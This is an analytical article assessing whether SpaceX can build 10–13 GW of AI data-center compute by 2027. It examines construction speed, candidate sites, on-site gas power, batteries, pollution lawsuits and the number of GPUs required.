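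Five months is also optimistic for the whole job. The first phase of Colossus 2 took seven and a half months from purchase to running chips, even though the building's shell was already standing. MiniHard probably took six or seven months, and SpaceX already had the land ready and an experienced workforce next door. The 7.5-month row in the table looks closest to SpaceX's record so far. At that pace, SpaceX would need about 6.3 GW under way throughout 2027, nearly twice what it had under way in November.

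Epoch AI's log gives another way to see the size of the jump. Its estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 490 MW in early April 2026 to 946 MW in mid-June, which is about 0.2 GW a month and the fastest stretch in the log. The 2027 plan requires four times that, every month for a year. (Epoch AI warns that its cooling estimates can be off by a factor of two in principle, but here they agree well with the figures in SpaceX's prospectus.)

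Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in August that SpaceX can repeat the construction. They wrote that five months per shell left "more than enough time to build many such shells by 2027", that SpaceX would probably improve on its first attempt, and that it could still convert old buildings where it found them. A crew that has built one MiniHard should build the next one faster, and the same drawings and equipment orders will serve for many. If Gun Range really takes four months, that would be some evidence of learning. But SpaceX has so far repeated the construction only within a few miles of the original site. Harress says SpaceX is expected to have six data centers in Southaven. If each matched MiniHard, they would supply 2.7 to 3 GW, less than a third of the 10 GW.

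### Workers, equipment and managers

Skilled labor already looks tight. In early October SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay to spend six weeks in Memphis or Southaven, plus a possible bonus, according to EconoTimes, which cites Business Insider's reporting on an internal email. Construction experience was an advantage but not a requirement. The company's plan to buy nearby homes, partly to house construction workers, also suggests that workers are scarce. Borrowing rocket staff for six weeks is a reasonable way to finish a few buildings before the end of the year, but it would not work well for staffing a dozen sites throughout 2027. Electricians in particular are hard to replace with volunteers.

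Equipment may be a tighter limit. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers for about 200 MW at Colossus 2, and at that ratio 10 GW would need about 6,000. SpaceX's newer buildings rely partly on large arrays of fans, so the real mix will differ, but manufacturers will still have to supply a comparable amount of cooling. Every building also needs transformers, which change voltage, and switchgear, which controls the electricity and cuts it off when something fails. Generating power on site shortens the wait for a grid connection but still requires this equipment. The day after Musk raised his target, Yu (2026) named power equipment as the emerging limit in *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm*. SpaceX usually orders more power and cooling than its current chips need, which should help if suppliers can deliver.

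Management's effect on the pace is harder to measure. In September, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported that Musk had put a new team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers, and that they were working very differently from the people who built the early ones in record time. If that means standard designs and fewer improvised fixes, it could slow construction in 2026 but speed it up in 2027, since improvisation is difficult to copy across many sites. Musk's personal attention is even harder to copy, because he has been giving Memphis four days a week and can't do the same for each of eight or more buildings spread over several states.

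SpaceX's largest test away from Memphis may come in Arizona. The company has proposed a campus of up to 6 GW in Cochise County, and Musk named the project Colossus 3 on 27 November, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). At full size, it would equal 12 or 13 MiniHards. The county was due to vote on the proposal on 9 December, and the state's attorney general has asked it to wait. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for the site, which may have to run on gas turbines until the grid is ready. Even with approval on 9 December, SpaceX would have less than 13 months before the end of 2027 to bring in workers, prepare the ground, find power and fill the buildings with chips. It could perhaps open part of the campus by then, but probably not most of it.

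## Could rocket campuses and the TeraFab site hold data centers?

Even on generous assumptions, the Memphis area can supply only a little over a third of the 13 GW. The 1.7 GW already installed there and six Southaven data centers the size of MiniHard would total at most 4.7 GW, leaving more than 8 GW for other sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider SpaceX's rocket campuses and the TeraFab site.

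### Starbase

Starbase, where SpaceX builds and launches its Starship rocket, is also the company's headquarters and, since 2025, a city with its own government. SemiAnalysis reportedly expects two data centers there, with a combined capacity of well over 1 GW. That would fit its September estimate, sent to subscribers, of more than 2 GW in total for new sites at Starbase and Colossus 2. If the Colossus 2 sites in that estimate were Gun Range and Spam, and each had the same capacity as MiniHard, they would account for 0.9 to 1 GW, leaving more than 1 GW for Starbase.

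Public records support at least part of this. On 8 September, six days before SemiAnalysis wrote to its subscribers, a consultant asked the Texas environmental regulator to authorize a SpaceX gas power plant near Brownsville. The filing, described in The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026), covers 35 turbines producing about 748 MW. SpaceX never mentions a data center in the filing, but gave computer processing as the site's primary industry. SemiAnalysis may well have found the site this way. SpaceX announced a data center there on 12 November, along with one in Arizona. It plans to spend more than $24 billion in Texas and about $50 billion in Arizona, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX To Invest $74 Billion Into Data Center Construction Projects* (2026), which quotes The Hill. So SemiAnalysis was right about Starbase, and told its subscribers two months before the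 announcement.

The article's subtitle, "Repurposing Rocket Ship Campuses", doesn't describe this site very well. The data center would go on 444 acres beside the Port of Brownsville, about 13 miles west of the launch pad. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026), SpaceX offered Brownsville $220 million for water and wastewater projects, Brownsville removed the land from its city limits at the company's request, and Starbase then annexed it. SemiAnalysis may also be thinking of a site on the rocket campus itself.

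Still, being next to a rocket campus helps. SpaceX has been putting up large buildings at Starbase for years, so it has managers and contractors nearby. Other companies are developing gas export terminals along the same ship channel, so large pipelines should be within reach. SpaceX executives lead the local government, which makes it very friendly to the company. Brownsville began a 90-day moratorium on data centers in early November, but it doesn't apply to land that now belongs to Starbase.

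SpaceX has less support outside the city. On 17 November the commissioners of Cameron County, which includes Starbase, voted 3–2 against considering a ten-year property tax break for the project. *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request* (Marigny, 2026) notes that the vote doesn't stop SpaceX from building, and the company has not said it will cancel or move the project. *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) reports that Starbase's own commission will consider a separate tax break on 9 December. That hearing is probably the December "approval" that Tom's Hardware mentioned, in which case it concerns taxes, not permission to build.

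State permission matters more, and SpaceX already has an important part of it. Edwards (2026) reports in *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* that the regulator issued the air permit for the 35 turbines on 16 November. The timing was fortunate for SpaceX. Governor Greg Abbott had paused data center permits in September while the state's grid operator collected information, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has pledged to halt data center approvals until Texans get "real protections". A halt would probably do more harm to later phases at Starbase than to the plant that already has its permit.

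The permitted plant is too small for what SemiAnalysis expects. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.85 GW of nameplate compute for each gigawatt of site power, so 750 MW would support about 0.6 GW, even with every turbine running. SpaceX may intend to add much more power. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* reported on 1 December that the company plans 4.3 GW of fuel cells at the site, enough for about 3.7 GW of compute. It adds that the computers there would train an AI model connected to SpaceX's planned orbital data centers. Those computers would count toward the 13 GW, but if SpaceX kept them for its own use, they would lend less support to the claim that it will be the biggest AI *cloud*.

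SpaceX has not published any dates for this work, and the September filing lists the start of both construction and operation as "TBD". The company expects the project to create about 5,550 construction jobs, which it would have to fill while building rockets at Starbase and data centers in Memphis. It has already had to borrow staff from other parts of the company for the Memphis work. But it has the land, an air permit and almost 13 months. At the pace of Colossus 2's first phase, it could start as late as mid-May 2027 and still finish by the end of the year. About 0.6 GW from Starbase in 2027 therefore seems realistic. To reach several gigawatts, SpaceX would have to build a much larger power supply from scratch in the same period.

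### TeraFab

TeraFab is a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The companies want it to cover 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building, according to Hong's *Everything's bigger in Texas* (2026). The first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs. For the whole project, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) reported a public notice in May that gave a minimum cost of $55 billion and a possible total of $119 billion.

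The site is the former Gibbons Creek coal plant. Intel is also a partner but has not disclosed what it will contribute. These details come from Park (2026), *SpaceX and Tesla Are Building Their Own $119 Billion Chip Factory*, which is apparently machine-written and deserves some caution. The article also says that SpaceX's listing documents called TeraFab a "general framework" without binding commitments. More partners may join, since Musk confirmed in October that SpaceX was talking to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC about the project, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*.

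Grimes County officials have been more welcoming than those in Cameron County. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SpaceX wins Texas county approval for Terafab reinvestment zone* that Grimes County's commissioners had voted 4–1 to create a reinvestment zone for the factory, a step toward a county tax break. The companies also applied to two school districts to limit the property's taxable value to roughly 48% of its appraised value for ten years per phase, for the tax that pays for running the schools. Texas added a $30 million grant. Agreements under the state program for school tax limits were active by early August, but construction is just beginning. In early December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed permits as its construction window opened.

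The evidence for a data center at TeraFab is thin. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite a clip of SpaceX representatives but don't quote it, and they call a data center only "likely", which suggests that the representatives didn't announce one outright. The clip may come from a meeting on 5 August, when SpaceX representatives took questions from commissioners and residents. *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* (Graves, 2026), a local television report on that meeting, has "data center" among its keywords, so the subject probably came up.

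SemiAnalysis also expects SpaceX to rent this data center to outside customers, but its reasons are behind the paywall. The obvious reason is the rental income, given what Anthropic and Google already pay. The site, a former coal plant, may also suit a data center because it has probably kept at least some of its connections to high-voltage transmission lines.

A "data center" in the plans could also be one of the chip factory's supporting buildings. A very large chip factory needs plenty of computing to run the production line, inspect the chips and test finished processors. The public notice in May described TeraFab as a "semiconductor manufacturing and advanced computing fabrication facility", which might refer to a data center but more naturally means a place that makes computing hardware. The companies' TeraFab website promotes chips for cars, robots and satellites, and includes no timetable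 or data center on the ground.

SemiAnalysis calls the TeraFab chip factory a "10GW+" project, presumably referring to the electricity it would use. That figure doesn't count toward the 13 GW and is unrelated to the 10 GW of new compute that Musk wants in 2027.

The TeraFab site will probably add no compute before 2028. SpaceX could put up a building like MiniHard there in time, but it would first have to clear and level the ground, secure power and get any state approvals a data center needs. The state may have stopped granting those approvals by then. SpaceX has not announced a data center at the site. If everything went well, it might be able to finish one building of about 0.5 GW late in 2027, which would be less than 4% of the target.

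Orbital data centers can't fill the gap either, because they are due in 2028 at the earliest. SpaceX's first AI satellite would carry an average of 120 kW of computing, according to the Miami Herald, so one gigawatt would take more than 8,000 of them.

### Arizona and the sites without names

The most important other site is in Cochise County, Arizona, and became public three days after the SemiAnalysis article. *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026) reported on 6 November that it would be the largest data center in the state. It may be the additional site that SemiAnalysis discusses behind its paywall, or the firm may not have known about it. According to *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026), county staff have since recommended granting the permit, despite heavy public opposition, ahead of the hearing on 9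 December.

A favorable vote would not bring 6 GW soon. SpaceX's plan relies on expanding a nearby power station from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW, Occhino reports. The $50 billion budget also looks small for a 6 GW campus. SpaceX plans to spend $24 billion on the first phase at Starbase, where it has a permit for 750 MW. That is about $32 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate $50 billion would pay for only about 1.6 GW in Arizona. Either the Arizona budget leaves out most of the chips, or it covers only the early part of the project.

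SpaceX is also planning a second rocket campus, in Louisiana. Engadget's *SpaceX is building a $100 billion 'Starbase' launch site in Louisiana* quotes a state press release from August that lists launch complexes, a propellant plant, power generation and housing, but no data center. SpaceX could add one, but the campus seems an unlikely source of compute in 2027 because SpaceX would be starting it from scratch.

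The table adds up the capacity of sites that SpaceX has named or that appear in local records. The middle column counts what SpaceX has installed or is expected to build around Memphis, plus what the permitted turbines at Starbase could support. The right-hand column shows the capacity if SpaceX completes everything it has proposed at each site, with site power converted to compute at the Colossus 2 ratio.

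| Place | With present plans and permits | If fully built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memphis and Southaven | Up to 4.7 GW | Up to 4.7 GW |
| Starbase | 0.6 GW | 3.7 GW |
| Cochise County, Arizona | None yet | 5.1 GW |
| TeraFab | None announced | None announced |
| Total | Up to 5.3 GW | Up to 13.5 GW |
| Short of 13 GW | At least 7.7 GW | None |

On paper, SpaceX has named enough land for the full 13 GW. But to reach that total by the end of 2027, it would have to finish the entire Arizona site and a fuel-cell plant of several gigawatts at Starbase within 13 months. Without those two projects, at least 7.7 GW, about 60% of the target, has no publicly named location.

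SemiAnalysis has presumably found some of the missing sites. If its figure of more than 9 GW includes 4.7 GW around Memphis and a little over 1 GW at Starbase, at least 3 GW must be somewhere else. That could include part of the Arizona capacity or sites that only subscribers know about. SpaceX could also buy or lease a half-finished data center from another developer, which would save months of preparation and might stay secret until the deal closed.

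## Where would the electricity come from?

Running 13 GW of compute at full load would take about 15.3 GW of site power, assuming the Colossus 2 ratio of about 0.85 GW of compute per gigawatt of site power. That is more than New York City uses on its hottest days. Musk expects about 15 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, so his power and compute forecasts are at least consistent. SpaceX plans to generate much of this electricity itself by burning natural gas beside its data centers. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter.

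### Why SpaceX doesn't wait for the grid

Before a utility can serve a very large new customer, it has to find enough generating capacity and often build new lines and a substation. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes how utilities tend to miss their dates. A utility tells a developer that it can supply, say, 500 MW in 2027, then changes the date to 2029 because it can't get large transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. By then the developer may have paid a large deposit, and the utility often pays no penalty for the delay. A two-year delay is unworkable for a company that constructs a building in five months.

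Power plants are also in short supply. SemiAnalysis counts only the steady demand that a new plant can reliably serve, which for wind and solar is much less than their peak output. On that measure, the US grid gains barely 15 GW a year, and new factories and homes need some of it. The analysts expect that by 2027 the country won't have enough capacity to meet demand and keep the reserves that grid operators must hold. The 10 GW of compute that Musk wants to add that year would need about 11.8 GW of electricity, nearly four-fifths of the grid's annual gain. SpaceX has no realistic chance of buying that much from utilities when its competitors want the same power.

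SemiAnalysis sells data on the companies that make on-site generators, so it has a commercial interest in these forecasts. But SpaceX chose on-site gas power in Memphis well before SemiAnalysis published them.

### Turbines on trailers, and the alternatives

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, heats it by burning gas and uses the expanding exhaust to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. A truck-mounted turbine arrives on trailers, mostly assembled. Workers park it on a prepared pad, connect it to a gas pipeline and run cables to a transformer. This can take weeks, compared with years for a conventional power station.

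The turbines in Southaven are called mobile, though each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long and 14 feet tall, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) identifies 33 of them as Solar SMT-130s with a combined output of about 495 MW, or 15 MW each.

Small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. They are loud, and without extra equipment they release a lot of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. They also still need a gas pipeline, so SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to look across the whole country for sites with access to gas.

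Permanent turbines take longer to install but can be larger and more efficient, and it makes more sense to fit them with expensive pollution controls. Gas engines, such as those from Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines, burn gas in cylinders to drive pistons that turn a generator. An operator can install dozens of them and switch them on and off as demand changes. Fuel cells, such as Bloom Energy's, produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. They are much quieter and release very little nitrogen oxide, which should help with permits and neighbors. Fuel cells and engines also come from different factories than the big turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that these newer suppliers made it far easier than many had feared to get around the shortage of turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens.

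### The power plant across the state line

After residents objected to the turbines beside Colossus 1, the Greater Memphis Chamber said in May 2025 that Colossus 2 would have no turbines in Memphis. xAI then bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven and ran power lines from there to the data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called this a "genius move" in September 2025. The plant is outside Memphis, so xAI technically kept the Chamber's promise, but people in southern Memphis still live close to it.

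The state line mattered because state agencies issue most air pollution permits in the United States. Mississippi officials wrote to xAI that it didn't need a permit for the turbines because they were "temporary" and "mobile", Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*. The exemption was for up to 12 months.

xAI also avoided the wait for new turbines by renting. Its main supplier was Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which in 2025 owned about 600 MW of gas turbines and had roughly 400 MW of them working for xAI. xAI accounted for 67% of the company's 1.7 GW order book. The two set up a joint venture, with Solaris holding 50.1%, to own another 900 MW. When Solaris didn't have enough machines of its own, it rented some from other companies.

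The plant grew very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Capacity | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Not stated | Route Fifty |
| February 2026 | 27 | About 495 MW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 46 | Not stated | Gizmodo |
| June 2026 | 57 | Not stated | Route Fifty |
| July 2026 | 69 | Over 1.2 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |

The early figures come from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), which draws on court filings. Gizmodo reported the May count from the state regulator. The February capacity is uncertain because SemiAnalysis gives 495 MW for 27 turbines, while Turbomachinery Magazine gives 495 MW for 33. Either is possible, since SemiAnalysis had seen some 35 MW machines at the site in 2025.

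From February to July, SpaceX added 42 turbines totaling about 0.7 GW, enough for roughly 0.6 GW of compute. MiniHard, which was built over roughly the same months, needs slightly less. So SpaceX has shown it can find power for one large building in about the time it takes to build it. In 2027 it would have to do this for eight or nine buildings at once, most of them far from Southaven.

### More data centers than power

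Knuhtsen and colleagues have identified 8 GW of power for 9 GW of data centers. They explain the gap by saying that SpaceX often finds the supply during construction. This is less reckless than it sounds, because SpaceX can rent turbines on trailers. If the building takes five months and the turbines take two or three, SpaceX can order the turbines after construction starts without delaying the site.

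The gap may be larger than 1 GW. SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether the 9 GW includes cooling and other overhead. If it covers only the computers, the sites would need about 10.6 GW in total, and the gap would be about 2.6 GW. An operator off the grid also needs spare generators, because some are always down for maintenance and because gas turbines lose output in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power.

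The planned supply falls further short of the 13 GW target. At the Colossus 2 ratio, 8 GW of electricity can run about 6.8 GW of compute at full load. SpaceX would need another 7 GW or so to run all 13 GW, unless the analysts have left out a lot of power that it will buy from utilities. It could still meet the target without that power, because the target counts nameplate compute, including any that is switched off. SpaceX has little reason to leave GPUs idle deliberately, since they would earn nothing, but delays of a few months at several large power plants could leave many of them without electricity.

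### How much gas equipment is available?

No good public estimate exists of how much equipment suppliers could deliver to SpaceX by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis tracks the available gas equipment quarter by quarter across more than 30 makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells, but only subscribers get the list. In its free articles, it forecasts that the market for on-site power equipment at data centers will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. That is two years after SpaceX's deadline, and other companies will want most of the equipment.

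The 69 turbines in Southaven average a little over 17 MW each. To generate 11.8 GW, SpaceX would need nearly 680 turbines of that size, or about ten plants the size of Southaven. It would have to add almost 1 GW of generation a month throughout 2027, seven times its pace in Southaven between February and July. Solaris's entire order book in 2025, including the machines for xAI, would have covered less than two months of those additions.

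SpaceX plans to supplement small turbines with other sources of power. The 4.3 GW of fuel cells planned for Starbase would cover more than a third of the 11.8 GW if Bloom Energy could deliver and install them all in a year. In Arizona, SpaceX hopes to draw on a much larger power station, perhaps with gas turbines as a stopgap. Both plans reduce the number of turbines SpaceX has to find, but they make it depend on two very large projects that have barely started.

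SpaceX can also move the mobile turbines it already has, which Knuhtsen and colleagues list as part of its plan. If a permanent plant takes over in Southaven, the mobile turbines there could power about 1 GW of compute at a new site and help it open quickly. Any estimate of SpaceX's total power has to count those turbines only once.

### Memphis after the mobile turbines leave

Colossus 2 is the only site where outsiders can compare most of the supply with the demand. In a mid-November follow-up, SemiAnalysis put the site's possible grid supply at about 1.2 GW and noted that the mobile turbines are due to retire by July 2027. That could leave the site more than 300 MW short.

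SemiAnalysis's figure for grid supply is consistent with the connection of almost 1 GW that Musk announced two weeks later. It would link Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, at 500 kilovolts. Voltgrid News reports that Memphis's city utility already supplies a little under 160 MW to the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 campuses combined. The new connection would bring the total to a little under 1.2 GW.

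TVA has confirmed much less. On 20 August its board approved a request for "more than 100 megawatts" from MZX Tech, the SpaceX affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site, and TVA has published no larger figure. That doesn't contradict Musk, because "more than 100" is only a minimum and the board didn't disclose the terms. The voltage supports his account, since a 100 MW customer would hardly need a 500-kilovolt line. But neither TVA nor Musk has said when the power will flow. Dan Pratt of TVA said SpaceX will build the lines and transformers itself. That lets SpaceX work at its own speed, though it will still have to find transformers, which are scarce enough to delay utilities too.

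The shortfall of more than 300 MW that SemiAnalysis describes seems to leave out the 41 permanent turbines that SpaceX has a permit for in Southaven. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to need 1,531 MW, which is 331 MW more than the 1.2 GW of grid power and about equal to that shortfall. The turbines have a capacity of 1.2 GW, and Heffernan says the plant is due by July 2027. Colossus 2 will have more power than it needs if the plant opens on time, but will fall short if the plant is late and the mobile turbines leave on schedule.

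| Source in the Memphis area | Capacity | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City utility | Under 0.16 GW | In use at both campuses |
| Solaris turbines at Colossus 1 | About 0.24 GW | On site in September 2025 |
| Mobile turbines in Southaven | Over 1.2 GW | Running in July 2026, due to retire by July 2027 |
| Permanent turbines in Southaven | 1.2 GW | Have an air permit, due by July 2027 |
| TVA connection | Almost 1 GW | Under construction, no date |

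Without the mobile turbines, these sources add up to about 2.6 GW, enough for about 2.2 GW of compute. Heffernan also lists the 900 MW Solaris venture as a separate source, but its machines may well already be in the table. SpaceX's plans for Memphis and Southaven could reach 4.7 GW of compute, which would need about 5.5 GW of electricity. More than half of that has no known source after July 2027, so SpaceX would probably have to keep the mobile turbines longer, build a second large gas plant or get much more power from TVA.

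Power may already be tight. The sources running in the summer total about 1.6 GW, and the 1.7 GW of chips SpaceX had installed by the end of September would need about 2 GW at full load. Chips rarely all run at full load together, and SpaceX may have added turbines since July, so the shortfall doesn't prove that any chips lack power. But the company forecasts 2.5 to 3 GW of nameplate compute at the end of December, nearly all of it in Memphis and Southaven. Even with the full TVA connection, SpaceX would struggle to run that much at once.

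### What the batteries can do

SpaceX is also installing batteries at Colossus 2. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container. In October, Heffernan put the total at 3.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 4.6 megawatt-hours per container. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX is now installing 5.9 GWh, with more to come, and the site could soon have the largest battery installation in the world.

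A gigawatt-hour measures an amount of energy, while a gigawatt measures the rate at which a site uses it. To find out how long a battery lasts, divide one by the other:

5.9 GWh ÷ 0.3 GW ≈ 20 hours

Full batteries could therefore cover a 300 MW shortfall for about 20 hours, or a little less after losses. A steady shortfall of that size adds up to 7.2 GWh a day, more than the batteries hold, so the site would be short of power again by the second day. SpaceX would have to recharge the batteries from some other source, because a site that is always short of power has no surplus to recharge them with.

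Batteries work much better when the shortage lasts only part of the day. Suppose the site needs 1.5 GW around the clock, and the grid can supply 1.2 GW during six busy hours and 1.7 GW the rest of the time. The batteries would provide 1.8 GWh during the busy hours. Over the other 18 hours, the grid could supply 3.6 GWh more than the site needs, enough to recharge the batteries even after losses. The grid would still have to supply more than 1.5 GW on average.

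The batteries are probably meant to let the campus leave the grid when TVA asks large customers to cut back. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) says that they could charge when demand is low and then replace grid power for four hours. A utility that is short of power only on a few hot afternoons can more easily accept a customer that stops drawing from the grid at those times. Spread over four hours, 5.9 GWh is just under 1.5 GW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the whole of Colossus 2 to draw. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has published the system's specifications, but the match suggests that SpaceX sized the batteries for this purpose.

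The batteries also protect the generators from sudden changes in demand. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they tend to work and pause at the same time, so the site's demand can jump by many megawatts in a moment. Batteries can change their output quickly enough to cover these jumps, which are too fast for a gas turbine. SpaceX may therefore need fewer spare turbines, though it still needs enough generation to meet average demand.

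### Noise and the nearby homes

The turbines run day and night, and some homes are only half a mile away. In June 2026 three residents filed a class action against xAI and SpaceX in federal court in Oxford, Mississippi, on behalf of an estimated 10,000 people. They called the noise "omnipresent and inescapable" (Tolomia, 2026, *Mississippi residents sued xAI and SpaceX over noise from a data center*). They want compensation for distress and lost property value, and a share of the companies' profits. *Musk’s xAI, Spacex Hit With Class Action Over Data Center ‘Nuisance’* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

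Neighbors told reporters about migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights, and Southaven's mayor advised them to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*. The case drew national attention in September, when NPR covered it in *Residents file lawsuit challenging noise pollution from Elon Musk's data center* (Eggers, 2026). Later that month, residents of southern Memphis filed another class action in Tennessee. They also complain of dust and ash on their properties, according to their law firm's page *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*.

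Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes to quiet the noise complaints and to house construction workers. They link to a Guardian article of 28 October about the noise lawsuit. At an assumed $300,000 each, 500 homes would cost $150 million, which is small relative to the project and about what Anthropic pays for Colossus 1 every four days. Owners who sell would presumably have less reason to ask a court to restrict the plant, although they might still want damages for past noise. The noise cases seem more likely to cost SpaceX money than to stop it from generating power.

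### The NAACP's case over air permits

The air pollution case is more dangerous for SpaceX because the plaintiffs want to shut the mobile turbines down. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 over 27 turbines that had no air permit. Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, describes the case on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The plaintiffs say the federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution. They want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose a fine for every day of violation.

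The alleged pollution has grown with the plant. Earthjustice says that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. By October, the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Most of the increase came from the number of turbines, which had grown about two and a half times.

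xAI's defense is that turbines on trailers are temporary mobile equipment and need no permit of the kind a fixed power plant does. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality has accepted this. The plaintiffs answer that there is nothing mobile about a plant that could power a city, an argument they made in May when they asked for an immediate halt, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. The permanent turbines are on firmer ground, because the state gave them an air permit on 10 March and later upheld it. The NAACP (2026) condemned that decision too, saying that regulators had ignored the public's concerns.

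The federal government then took xAI's side. On 15 June, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It argued that national security was at stake, with support from a Pentagon declaration. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also called for intervention. In July, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency backed the motion, even though, by Earthjustice's account, the agency had ruled earlier in the year that such turbines need permits before they can run.

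Judge Debra Brown has so far allowed the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI to continue. On 20 October she let the Justice Department join the case but not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department responded by filing a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and confirmed the NAACP's right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026).

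The judge also wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan (CNBC, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). That undercuts xAI's main defense, although she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting. No public reports indicate that any court has ordered the turbines to stop.

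If a court ordered SpaceX to stop running the mobile turbines before their replacements were ready, SpaceX would lose more than 1.2 GW and have perhaps 0.4 GW left for all its Memphis computing. Its nameplate compute wouldn't change, but customers would probably not keep paying for machines that were off. Each month of delay in court makes such a shortfall less likely, since the mobile turbines are due to retire by July 2027 anyway.

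The case could matter more for sites that SpaceX hasn't built yet. Turbomachinery Magazine says the outcome could shape for years how regulators across the country treat such plants. If SpaceX loses, it may need a full permit before it switches on the first turbine at each new site, which it didn't need in Southaven.

In Texas, at least, the need for an air permit might not slow SpaceX down much, since the state took ten weeks to issue the one for the turbines near Brownsville. At that pace, a company that applied on the day construction started would have its permit well before it finished a building that takes five months.

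## Could SpaceX get enough chips?

To add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Depending on the price, that would be between 15% and 40% of what Nvidia expects to sell in about the same period. Nvidia has apparently promised SpaceX a large share, but neither company has said how large.

### How many GPUs make 10 GW?

Nvidia sells both the GB300 and Vera Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs, with the other processors and networking they need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts GB300 servers at 1,944 watts per GPU, or about 140 kW per rack. It adds 14% for other computing equipment, presumably mostly storage and the network between racks.

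1,944 W × 1.14 ≈ 2.2 kW per GPU

10,000,000 kW ÷ 2.2 kW ≈ 4.5 million GPUs

MiniHard gives nearly the same answer, since 450 to 500 MW for 220,000 GB300s is 2.0 to 2.3 kW each. Cape Fear Advisors assumed 1.4 to 2.0 kW, which is probably too low because the GPU alone draws about 1.4 kW.

Vera Rubin's power draw is less certain. Before the launch, each rack was usually expected to draw 190 to 230 kW, depending on how hard the operator runs the chips. Dividing by 72 GPUs and adding the same 14% gives 3.0 to 3.6 kW per GPU.

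| System | Power per GPU | GPUs needed for 10 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 | 2.2 kW | 4.5 million |
| Vera Rubin, lower setting | 3.0 kW | 3.3 million |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 3.6 kW | 2.8 million |

SpaceX's definition of "all-in" may leave out the equipment between the racks. In that case, SpaceX would need 3.1 to 3.8 million Vera Rubin GPUs.

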